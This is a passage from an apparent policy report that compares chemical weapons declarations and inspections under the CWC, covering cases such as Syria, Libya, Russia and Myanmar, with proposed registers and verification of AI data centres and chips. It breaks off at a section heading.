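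A record of no violations means much less if inspectors often miss them. Suppose the 2,466 OCPF inspections were a random sample and each was certain to expose any violation. Finding no violations would then give 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.12%, or roughly five of today's 4,441 inspectable OCPFs. If inspectors would catch only one violation in ten, the same record would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.2%, or about 54 sites. The sample isn't really random, so these rough figures are only illustrative.

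The detection rate probably varies greatly with the type of violation. A permanent production line for nerve agents would need special equipment that is hard to remove in five days, and two experienced chemists would have a good chance of noticing it. They would be much less likely to discover that a multipurpose reactor had made one illegal batch eight months earlier. The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence against large, permanent weapons production in the declared plants that inspectors have visited, but weak evidence against short production runs.

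Most sites are still probably compliant, mainly because a government that wanted chemical weapons would be foolish to make them at a plant it had declared to the OPCW. We should therefore expect few violations at declared plants whether inspections are strict or lenient, so finding none does little to show how strict the inspections are.

The OPCW already has a better way to measure detection, which it uses on laboratories. Twice a year it tests whether they can identify the relevant chemicals in prepared environmental samples, and it offers optional samples containing only traces of them. It could test inspection teams in a similar way, with a government's help. A factory could hide a harmless stand-in for an illegal product, alter its records to match and host a team that didn't know about the exercise. A few dozen such trials would show more about how well inspections work than another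 thousand clean reports.

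## State chemical programmes left out of declarations

The best-documented cases of governments hiding chemical weapons from the OPCW involve armed forces and state research bodies, not the civilian plants that undergo routine inspections. Syria and Libya each declared part of their arsenal and hid the rest, much of which became known only after the government fell. The United States also accuses Russia, Iran and Myanmar of leaving weapons programmes out of their declarations, which none of the three has admitted.

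### What Syria declared in 2013

Syria joined the Convention in autumn 2013. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States had threatened air strikes in response. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. Ships took most of the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

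According to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), inspectors had by then verified the destruction of all the chemicals Syria had declared as weapons. They were still returning to five destroyed production sites to check that the plugs sealing them were intact. The Secretariat spent 1,395 inspector days on Syria that year, almost half as many as it spent on civilian industry worldwide.

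Syria's declaration was the weak point. In 2014 the OPCW Secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team to investigate its shortcomings, and an Office of Special Missions took over the work in June 2025 (OPCW, 2026). By March 2026 Syria had resolved only seven of the 26 issues the Secretariat has reported. The Director-General told the Executive Council that month that the other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared, or whose fate inspectors could not confirm.

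The Secretariat knew for a decade that Syria's declaration had serious gaps, but it could not fill them while Assad's government controlled access to the scientists, documents and military bases. In April 2021 member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first such suspension in the treaty's history. Syria still made no meaningful effort to comply, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022).

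Whether a state files its routine declarations is a poor guide to its honesty about weapons. Syria under Assad kept up some of these declarations throughout. The OPCW's list of filing dates shows that it submitted its yearly trade figures for Schedule 3 chemicals in May 2024, more than five weeks late and seven months before Assad fell. The new government is far more open about the old weapons, but it had filed nothing for 2024 by the end of March 2026.

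### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the Secretariat began visiting suspect locations in March 2025. The table draws on the Director-General's statement and two news articles. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) carries a Reuters report, and Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026) comes from SANA, the Syrian state news agency.

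| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Inspectors take a sample at an undeclared location that tests positive for a chemical warfare agent |
| November 2025 | Samples from another location show signs of nerve agents |
| January 2026 | Syria hands over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages |
| May 2026 | Reuters reports that Syria has found raw materials and munitions like those used in wartime gas attacks |
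| August 2026 | Inspectors verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification in Syria since 2014 |
| By September 2026 | Syria finds another production facility and a chemical for making nerve agents, and declares two storage sites |
| October 2026 | Syria has handed over about 100,000 documents in total, according to SANA |

More than 100 locations may have played a part in Syria's chemical weapons programme, and inspectors visited 20 of them in the year to March 2026. At that pace, visiting the rest would take at least four more years. Syria says it has neither the money nor the expertise to do the work alone, and the OPCW is short of a quarter of its budget. Syria's ambassador to the United Nations has also said that Israeli attacks obstructed some of the searches.

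A cooperative government can still lose evidence. In August 2025, weapons experts from the Assad era told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the new authorities to leave them in place, and both sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

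Syria opened an investigation, and the missing cylinders may reflect confusion rather than concealment. But the episode suggests that the office dealing with the OPCW did not know what was happening at a Syrian army base, which is a problem for any system that relies on one government office to answer for the whole state.

Relations have since stayed good. In September 2026 Syria was working with inspectors to destroy previously undeclared weapons (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). In November the OPCW's new Director-General praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Both articles come from SANA, which has a strong interest in publicising such praise, but the UN's disarmament chief independently confirmed the destruction of the bombs.

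### Libya's missing shells

Libya joined the Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of sulphur mustard, a blister agent. In 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new authorities declared another 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs. These held 1.3 tonnes of mustard, so Gaddafi's government had hidden about 5% of its stock.

Closer checks of the declared stock would not have exposed a few hundred shells somewhere else in a very large country.

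Iran may also have left a transfer of these shells out of its declarations. The State Department believes Iran supplied them in 1987 for Libya's war with Chad. Photographs show Persian markings on the cases, including what is probably a manufacturing date in March or April 1986. In December 2012 the Secretariat asked member states for information about where the weapons came from. Iran has never declared a transfer. The markings are good evidence of who made the shells, but they don't show who sent them to Libya or when.

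### Russia's alleged nerve-agent programme

Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than any other state, and finished destroying them in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and 1980s. A British woman later died after exposure to the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with another Novichok.

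The chemical evidence is strong. OPCW experts confirmed Britain's identification of the poison used on the Skripals, and the findings of German, French and Swedish laboratories in Navalny's case.

Chemical analysis can identify the poison but not who used it. The State Department links the attacks to Russia using British identification and video of Russian military intelligence officers, and the fact that Russia's security service was following Navalny when he fell ill. If Russia carried out the attacks, it must have had a Novichok that it never declared. But a small laboratory could make enough for an assassination, so the poisonings are much weaker evidence of a large arsenal.

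The State Department also says that three state institutes, two of them under the armed forces, have worked on chemical weapons. One of them, GosNIIOKhT, developed the Novichoks and has expanded its research and testing since 2016. The public version of the report gives few details of the evidence about the institutes' recent work.

Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. In October 2021 the United States and 44 other countries sent it formal questions about Navalny. Russia replied, but the 45 countries complained that it had not answered their questions.

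Russia and the United States disagree partly about what the treaty requires. Russia argues that it need only declare sites used "primarily for" developing chemical weapons, while the United States thinks it must declare all development sites. Russia's reading has some basis, because the word "primarily" appears in Article III. But the same clause expressly covers laboratories and test sites, and under Russia's reading a government could avoid declaring weapons work by moving it into an institute that mostly does something else.

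Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments accused Russia of poisoning him. They said samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in South American frogs and more poisonous than the nerve agent VX. Russia denies poisoning him and sent the OPCW a series of notes. Epibatidine is not on any of the treaty's Schedules, but the Director-General replied to the five governments that using any toxic chemical to kill someone makes it a chemical weapon.

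The accusations in the war in Ukraine concern chemicals that are much easier to obtain. The United States (2025) told the OPCW that an American laboratory had found chloropicrin and the riot-control agent CS in a mask filter from a Russian attack in November 2024. Germany and the Netherlands reached similar conclusions. The United States later said that Ukraine had reported more than 11,000 chemical attacks and that Russian factories were making chemical grenades on an industrial scale.

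OPCW teams have confirmed that several battlefield samples from Ukraine contain CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. They have not said who used it, because member states have given the Secretariat a mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other, and in July 2025 Russia asked for an OPCW technical visit of its own.

Chloropicrin is a Schedule 3 chemical with ordinary uses in farming, so these accusations are more closely tied to civilian industry than the poisonings are. Even a correct declaration by a chloropicrin plant would not show whether the army was putting its product into grenades.

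### Russia's absence from the Schedule 1 list

Twenty-four states declared planned activity for 2026 at facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the OPCW, and Russia was not one of them. The United States says Russia has declared protective research with these chemicals, and the treaty allows a state to make them for that purpose only at declared facilities, so Russia's absence could look like concealment.

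Earlier records weaken the inference. Russia was also missing from the list for 2025, and the State Department noted in 2022 that Russia had declared no such facility. Germany is also missing from both lists. Like Russia, it reported Schedule 1 transfers for 2023 and 2024 but no production facility.

A state can lawfully import small amounts of the chemicals for research instead of making them. The treaty also let states with old arsenals keep limited quantities for permitted work. Either could explain how Russia does its research without a declared facility. The United States can still reasonably ask where the chemicals come from, but absence from the list adds very little to the case against Russia. Iran, which the United States accuses of several violations, is on both lists.

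### American findings on Iran, China and Myanmar

The United States publishes more detailed accusations than any other government. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" when the United States has decided that a state broke its obligations, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect this but is unsure of the facts or the law. The department draws on intelligence, inspections, published material and the accused government's statements, and it keeps some of its findings secret.

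The findings below come from the State Department's 2022 report on the Convention. In July 2025 the United States (2025) was still raising the issue of Iran's compliance at the OPCW.

| Country | Finding | Main public evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Non-compliant: did not declare the shells sent to Libya, a facility for filling weapons, or its stock of the riot-control agent CR | The Libyan shells; mustard-filled mortar rounds found in Iraq in 1991; Iranian sales material | Rejects the accusations and stresses that it was a victim of Iraqi chemical attacks |
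| China | Not certified as compliant, because of research on drugs and toxins that could serve as weapons | Work by scientists at military institutes | Says the treaty lets states choose their own methods of law enforcement |
| Myanmar | Non-compliant: did not declare a mustard programme from the 1980s or its factory at Tonbo | Photographs of reactors, staff and workers filling a bomb | Civilian officials promised to pass on the evidence; the army did not admit the programme |

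The evidence on Iran varies in strength. The CR finding is the easiest to check, because Iran's defence ministry openly advertises a spray containing CR, but it is also the least serious, since police may lawfully use riot-control agents. The 165 mortar rounds that UN inspectors found in Iraq matter more. Iraq said they were Iranian. It was not a neutral source, having fought Iran for eight years, but laboratory tests found more impurities in the rounds' mustard than Iraqi-made mustard usually contained.

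The concern about China involves drugs that can knock people out or kill them, such as relatives of the painkiller fentanyl. The State Department calls these pharmaceutical-based agents. Russian special forces used fentanyl derivatives to end a siege at a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died.

The State Department says that scientists at a Chinese military institute have expressed interest in military uses of such drugs and have made and tested some of them. Researchers at military medical institutions have also studied powerful toxins. Both kinds of work could serve medicine or defence against attack. The public evidence shows a capability and some interest, but no weapon. This is presumably why the United States says only that it cannot certify China's compliance.

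China has done little to settle the matter. Its officials postponed a bilateral meeting on the Convention in 2020, citing "technical reasons", and cancelled a proposed new date in early 2022. In December 2021 member states decided, by 85 votes to 10, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. China, Iran, Russia and Syria had jointly opposed the decision.

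The declaration system would reveal almost nothing about this kind of research. In 2014 the chemistry department of an Iranian military university tried to buy kilograms of the sedative medetomidine from Chinese exporters, enough for more than 10,000 doses. A factory making an unlisted chemical of this type need not be declared until it produces 200 tonnes a year. A laboratory could therefore work on such a weapon for years without its government having to declare it as an industrial site.

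Myanmar is the one case here that also involves ordinary industry. The State Department says Myanmar's government failed to declare three fertiliser plants and a methanol plant, all under the energy ministry. If so, the state left out plants it owned, perhaps only because nobody passed the information on. However, the accusation is based on the plants' probable capacity, while declarations under the treaty depend on actual output. Myanmar has since sent the OPCW updates to its list of plants, and these updates may include the four plants.

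The pattern fits the view that states hide what matters most to them, but it also reflects where intelligence agencies look. They watch military laboratories closely and have little reason to search for an undeclared dye factory. The public record would probably look much the same if governments had left hundreds of harmless civilian plants out of their declarations.

### How a challenge inspection would work

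The treaty deals with hidden sites through challenge inspections. The main steps, from Article IX and Part X of the Verification Annex, are as follows.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accusing state names the site and submits the information behind its suspicion | None |
| The Executive Council may stop the inspection if 31 of its 41 members agree | 12 hours after it receives the request |
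| The Director-General notifies the accused state | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the landing |
| The host brings the team to the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of the landing |
| The host gives the team access inside | Within 108 hours of the landing |
| The team inspects | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

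The accused state can therefore have 120 hours between learning of the inspection and letting the team inside, the same as the minimum notice for a routine visit to a dye factory. Unlike before a routine visit, inspectors can watch the exits for much of that time. A truck could remove 75 cylinders in an afternoon, but it would have to pass the inspectors.

Once inside, the team still has to negotiate managed access to particular rooms. A host with a large military base could use up much of the 84 hours arguing over which rooms inspectors may enter.

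No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, but OPCW inspectors train for them. In 2018, for example, they practised parts of the procedure in Canada and visited Romania to prepare for a full exercise.

### The *Yinhe* affair

A 1993 incident, before the treaty came into force, shows what a state risks by accusing another. That July, the United States said that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying two chemical weapons ingredients, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. China denied it. American ships and aircraft followed the vessel, which was stranded in international waters for about three weeks while the governments argued over what to do.

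They eventually agreed on an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials searched the ship with American technical advisers and Chinese representatives present. By 4 September they had established that neither chemical was on board. China demanded an apology and compensation, but the United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

The affair shows the risk of relying on intelligence, because the Americans were confident enough in theirs to confront a major power in public and were wrong. It also shows that an inspection can help the accused, since a search took about ten days to settle a question that weeks of Chinese denials had not.

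A challenge inspection of a military site would rarely produce such a clear answer. A ship has a fixed number of containers, and a crew under constant watch can't easily get rid of one. If inspectors found nothing at a military institute after 120 hours, the accusing state could say the host had removed the evidence, and the host could say it was innocent. The accusing state would have used its strongest tool and might be in a worse position than before.

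### Why no state has asked for one

The political risk of accusing another state can't be the main obstacle to demanding an inspection, although political risk is the usual explanation. Forty-five countries formally questioned Russia over Navalny's poisoning. The United States has publicly called Russia and Iran violators and imposed sanctions on both over chemical weapons work. It says that some of its sanctions on Russia will stay until Russia accepts on-site inspections, yet it has never used its treaty right to demand one.

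The accused state could not easily block a request for an inspection. It would need 31 votes on the Council, and only 15 countries in the entire membership opposed Syria's suspension. Fear of retaliation is a more plausible deterrent. Russia could respond to an inspection of one of its military institutes by demanding access to a British or American one, which no defence ministry would welcome.

Fear of making a false accusation fits the Russian case well. The evidence that someone used a Novichok is very good, but it doesn't show where any remaining stock is. A search of the wrong building would give Russia a propaganda victory, as the *Yinhe* search did for China.

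US unwillingness to reveal intelligence may matter most for China. A state that requests an inspection must give the information behind its suspicion, and the State Department keeps part of its case against China secret. But the US concern is about the purpose of China's research, and inspecting a laboratory seems unlikely to settle that.

Neither of these last two explanations works for Myanmar. The United States knows where the Tonbo factory is, and the original buildings are still standing, so the chance of an embarrassing mistake was fairly small. It had already revealed much of its evidence in September 2020, when it showed Myanmar's officials photographs and building plans.

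The United States still chose talks. Its stated policy is to try diplomacy before it considers a challenge inspection, and Myanmar's civilian government seemed willing to cooperate. The talks stopped after the army seized power in February 2021, but no country then requested an inspection. The most likely reason is that a 1980s programme in a poor country was not important enough to justify the first challenge inspection in history. If so, the lack of a precedent discourages states from requesting inspections in minor cases, while serious cases are too risky, and the first request becomes a bigger step with each year that passes without one.

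The United States has accused Sudan of using chemical weapons in its civil war, and Sudan has set up a committee to investigate. Sudan's declaration for 2024 reached the OPCW five weeks early and reported no declarable activity. The OPCW's Secretariat can't resolve the dispute itself. The Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that his staff had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action on Sudan and had no authority to act on their own initiative.

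## What could be declared about AI data centres

No treaty yet requires governments to declare AI data centres. In April 2026, international proposals to control computing power were still concepts or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, seven of which include a register of AI chip locations. A government could compile such a register much as it lists chemical plants, but most of the entries would need new units of measurement.

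### Counting computing power

The CWC sets most of its thresholds in tonnes a year. For AI, the closest substitute is the number of specialised chips at a site, adjusted for speed. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion calculations a second in a standard number format. A chip 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

A chip count shows how much computing a site could do, just as a chemical plant's capacity shows how much it could produce. To measure the computing a site has done, researchers count the calculations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model.

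Electrical power is a third measure, and the easiest for outsiders to check. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). But each year, new chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt, so the same power supply could support about four times as much computing after three years. With a threshold set in megawatts, sites with large amounts of computing would soon not have to be declared. Power is more useful for checking whether a declared chip count is plausible.

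| Chemical declaration | Data-centre equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plant site and address | Buildings in one place under one operator | Fast cables can make separate sites work as one |
| Owner and operator | Ultimate owner, operator and largest customers | Customers can rent through resellers |
| Chemicals and quantities | Chip types, numbers and serial numbers | Owners can change the chips without changing the building |
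| Production capacity | H100-equivalents, network links and power capacity | Chips become more efficient every year |
| Main activities | Shares of computing time spent on training, on running models for users and on other work | The mix can change within hours |
| Planned activity | Chips on order and new power connections | Companies often keep orders secret |
| Imports and exports | Every chip received or sent, including within the country | Smugglers don't report |

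### A sample declaration

The form below is for an invented country, Arvenia, and its state-owned cloud provider, National Cloud. A type A chip counts as one H100 and a type B chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Kestrel Valley data centre, three halls, with address and coordinates |
| Ultimate owner | Finance ministry, 70%; state pension fund, 30% |
| Operator | National Cloud |
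| Chips on 30 September 2026 | 16,000 of type A and 4,000 of type B, or 26,000 H100-equivalents; serial numbers in a confidential annex |
| Networks | Halls 1 and 2 form one cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents; Hall 3 is separate and has 6,000 |
| Power | 40 MW connection; highest draw this quarter 29 MW |
| Use, by share of computing time | Halls 1 and 2: running models for customers 70%, training 20%, scientific work 10%. Hall 3: withheld |
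| Customers with over 10% of capacity | Health ministry; a private AI developer; defence ministry (all of Hall 3) |
| Planned expansion | 8,000 more type B chips by June 2027; connection rising to 60 MW |
| Chips received this quarter | 1,000 of type B, imported from the manufacturer |
| Chips sent out this quarter | 500 of type A, to National Cloud's coastal site |

Another government could check parts of this form from a distance. If a type A chip and its supporting equipment need 1.3 kilowatts and a type B chip needs 2, the site should draw about 29 MW at full load, which matches the entry. If satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for 80 MW, Arvenia would need to explain the difference. The manufacturer's records should also list the 1,000 imported chips.

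The declaration form has an entry for the data centre's ultimate owner, which China's chemical declarations can leave unclear. Use is the hardest entry to verify, because inspectors can't confirm from a power bill that training took only 20% of the computing time.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty with its own declaration rules. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt, possibly for decades. The chip register's thresholds are so low because it is one part of this much larger plan.

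| What the draft measures | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one place or on one fast network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

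Some existing models were trained with more compute than the training ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, used about three times the permitted maximum.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the first threshold by accident. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared set of 16 could therefore train a small model, but would need years to train a banned one.

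Each government would have 120 days to find its covered chips and submit a register with their location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days, whereas governments update their lists of OCPFs only once a year. It would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve it. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

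The draft also requires governments to bring chips together in monitored sites. The CWC has no similar requirement for civilian industry. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger monitored sites, but could keep ownership and use them remotely. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of an international airport, the same travel limit as in the CWC.

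Centralising AI chips in fewer data centres would address a problem that the OPCW has never solved in China, which has far more chemical sites than inspectors can visit. If China could have moved its dye factories into 50 industrial parks, inspectors could have covered far more of them. Chips are much easier to move than chemical reactors, and many customers already use them remotely.

The deadlines in the draft don't quite agree. The main text gives governments 120 days to gather all covered chips, while an appendix sets deadlines of day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, day 10 for those above 1,000, day 100 for those above 100, and the second year for the smallest. The slower timetable is more believable, because the draft also says that clusters below 100 H100-equivalents will probably be difficult to find.

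A fixed threshold would also give less protection over time. According to a trend that Scher and colleagues cite, better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. The draft tries to prevent this erosion by restricting AI research, which is far more intrusive than a register. The CWC's tonnage thresholds don't have this problem because a tonne of a weapons ingredient makes roughly as much poison now as it did in 1997.

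### A lighter alternative

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that most declarations go to national governments. Companies would tell their own governments about large data centres, the biggest training runs and large jobs for foreign cloud customers. Auditors would later receive anonymised reports on how the data centres were being used. An international agency would check that each country's system worked, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Each of these chips would have a unique number in a registry.

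| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Belfield's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Make the largest training runs known, safe and secure |
| Main training threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time |
| Who must report | Governments, for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Mainly the five to ten biggest companies |
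| Who checks | International body, with American and Chinese inspectors | National regulators, under an international agency |
| Reason to join | Members may keep and use AI chips | Members may import the best chips |

Belfield's plan would be cheaper and much easier to start. But it relies on a national regulator being independent of the companies it checks, and in Arvenia the finance ministry owns the main company. The threat to cut off chip imports would also be less effective against China as its own chip industry grows. The plan built on American reporting duties that lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order that required them in January 2025.

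Other proposals set different thresholds: according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would start licensing at about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) at about 1,000.

### Applying the chemical record

Chinese officials know about many chemical plants because companies need permission to build them. Data centres leave similar traces, including building permits, grid connections and chip orders. A government could refuse to connect a 10 MW site to the grid until its operator had registered. Any licence would need to cover the chips as well as the building, because an operator can replace old chips with much faster ones without building anything.

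Rented computing weakens this approach, because a complete register of chips can still reveal little about who is using them. The company that runs a chemical reactor normally knows what it is making, but a cloud provider may not know what its customers are doing. An AI developer could rent 5,000 chips from each of four providers and never appear as an owner. National Cloud's form would list that developer only if it used more than 10% of the site, and even then a reseller's name might appear instead.

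Vague categories would cause errors, as they have in chemical declarations. "Main use" would be even harder to declare for a data centre, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night. Declaring the share of computing time spent on each use would be better than choosing a single label, though companies would still need clear instructions on how to count work such as adjusting an existing model for one customer.

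The definition of a site needs similar care. Under the draft agreement, a university with two eight-chip H100 servers in one building is at the limit of 16 chips and has nothing to declare. A third server would bring all 24 chips under the rules. Chips in different buildings also count together if a fast enough network connects them. Two departments that share a building might not know about each other's servers, so neither would realise that together they had crossed the threshold.

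Matching import reports against export reports should work better for chips than for chemicals, where 70% of the larger declared transfers show a mismatch. Matching chips by serial number would avoid the mismatches that arise when litres are confused with kilograms, or when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January. The supply chain is also narrow, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making almost all of the most advanced processors and three firms making the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

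Public records already show who owns much of the world's stock of advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

Matching fails when the buyer and seller both have a reason not to report a sale, as with smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls. The manufacturer's records would still show that the chips existed and who first bought them, which would give investigators a place to start.

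Transfers within one country are another gap, because no foreign government has a record to compare. When National Cloud sends 500 chips to its coastal site, the same company records both the shipment and the receipt. The CWC doesn't track movements like this. The draft's 14-day notice would let inspectors watch the move, but only if National Cloud reported it.

A company with several sites could also stay below a threshold at each of them. Suppose the threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents and a company ran five sites with 9,000 each. A list of sites above the threshold would leave out all 45,000. Chemical declarations have the same weakness, but it matters more for data centres because a company can link them by cable and run them as one, which it can't do with chemical reactors. A register should therefore include each company's national total as well as the figures for each site.

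### Whether AI sites are easier to find than chemical plants

Large AI data centres are few and conspicuous. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW of power and a cooling plant that looks unusually large beside a fairly small building. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, many of them not for AI. By comparison, China alone declares 1,450 chemical plant sites, and a factory that makes declarable chemicals may look the same from the air as one that doesn't.

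*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that suppliers' records could also reveal hidden data centres, because these need many specialised parts besides chips. Outsiders could test whether a country's list was complete, which nobody outside the OPCW can do for chemical plants. Epoch AI has already used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, so a declaration that left out several of them would be obviously wrong.

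The case is much weaker for smaller sites. The table's figures for size and appearance come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last column comes from Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About a day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
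| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 117 days |

An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The sample included only four sites below 10 MW, though, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, compared with about 5,500 declared chemical facilities. If the threshold for declaration is low, AI sites are more numerous than chemical plants and just as hard to recognise.

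How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement bans. Under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could train a banned model in less than two weeks. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would need about 32 years to reach. A high limit makes small hidden sites nearly harmless at first, but they become more dangerous as training methods improve.

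*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes large clusters, which governments would very probably know about, from small secret ones, which a cheat would therefore have reason to use. Several small sites might also work together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a register of large sites alone would miss an important route to a powerful model.

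A determined government could also disguise a large site. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines all draw heavy, steady power, and some American mines use up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be hard to conceal.

### A data centre that serves civilians and the military

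The entry for Kestrel Valley's Hall 3 would be the hardest part of the form to negotiate. National Cloud runs the whole site, sells computing to hospitals and AI companies from two halls, and reserves Hall 3 for the defence ministry. An agreement could handle Hall 3 in at least three ways.

| Rule | What other governments would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every site above a threshold | The location, the owner and all 26,000 H100-equivalents | The army's purpose, and any site below the threshold |
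| Exempt military sites | Halls 1 and 2, or nothing if Arvenia calls the whole site military | At least 6,000 H100-equivalents, and any chips that later move into Hall 3 |
| Declare location only | The address | The number of chips, their use, planned growth and transfers |

The exemption is the worst of the three, especially in a state-led economy. A private cloud company that handed a hall to the army would want a contract and payment, which would leave records. In Arvenia the state is on both sides of the deal and could relabel a hall by issuing a single letter. The rule would also fail if the army rented computing time in Halls 1 and 2, because the same chip might serve a hospital in the morning and the army in the afternoon.

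Declaring only locations would require less of governments, but it would add little for the largest sites, which satellites can find anyway. It would help more with medium-sized sites that look like ordinary buildings, because other governments would know where to look. But they couldn't tell from locations alone whether Kestrel Valley had doubled its computing power since the last declaration.

The best rule is probably to declare every site above the threshold and allow the government to withhold some details about military halls. Arvenia's form, for example, gives Hall 3's capacity and main customer but not its use. The draft agreement also includes military data centres, but it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive ones. The draft acknowledges that the agreement could lose support if countries saw the different treatment as unfair.

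The CWC offers some precedent for declaring military facilities, since China declares a small facility run by its Academy of Military Sciences. But the CWC bans chemical weapons outright, so a member has no lawful weapons production to protect. Most AI agreements would let armed forces keep using AI, so they would have legitimate secrets in the same buildings as the chips that other governments want to count. Harack and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

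Defence ministries would also object, because a register with coordinates doubles as a list of targets. The draft agreement allows members, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force against AI hardware to stop someone from building superintelligence. One stated advantage of bringing chips together is that they would be easier to disable. A general in Arvenia might see that as a good reason to omit Hall 3 from its declaration.

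### Who supports declarations or outside checks

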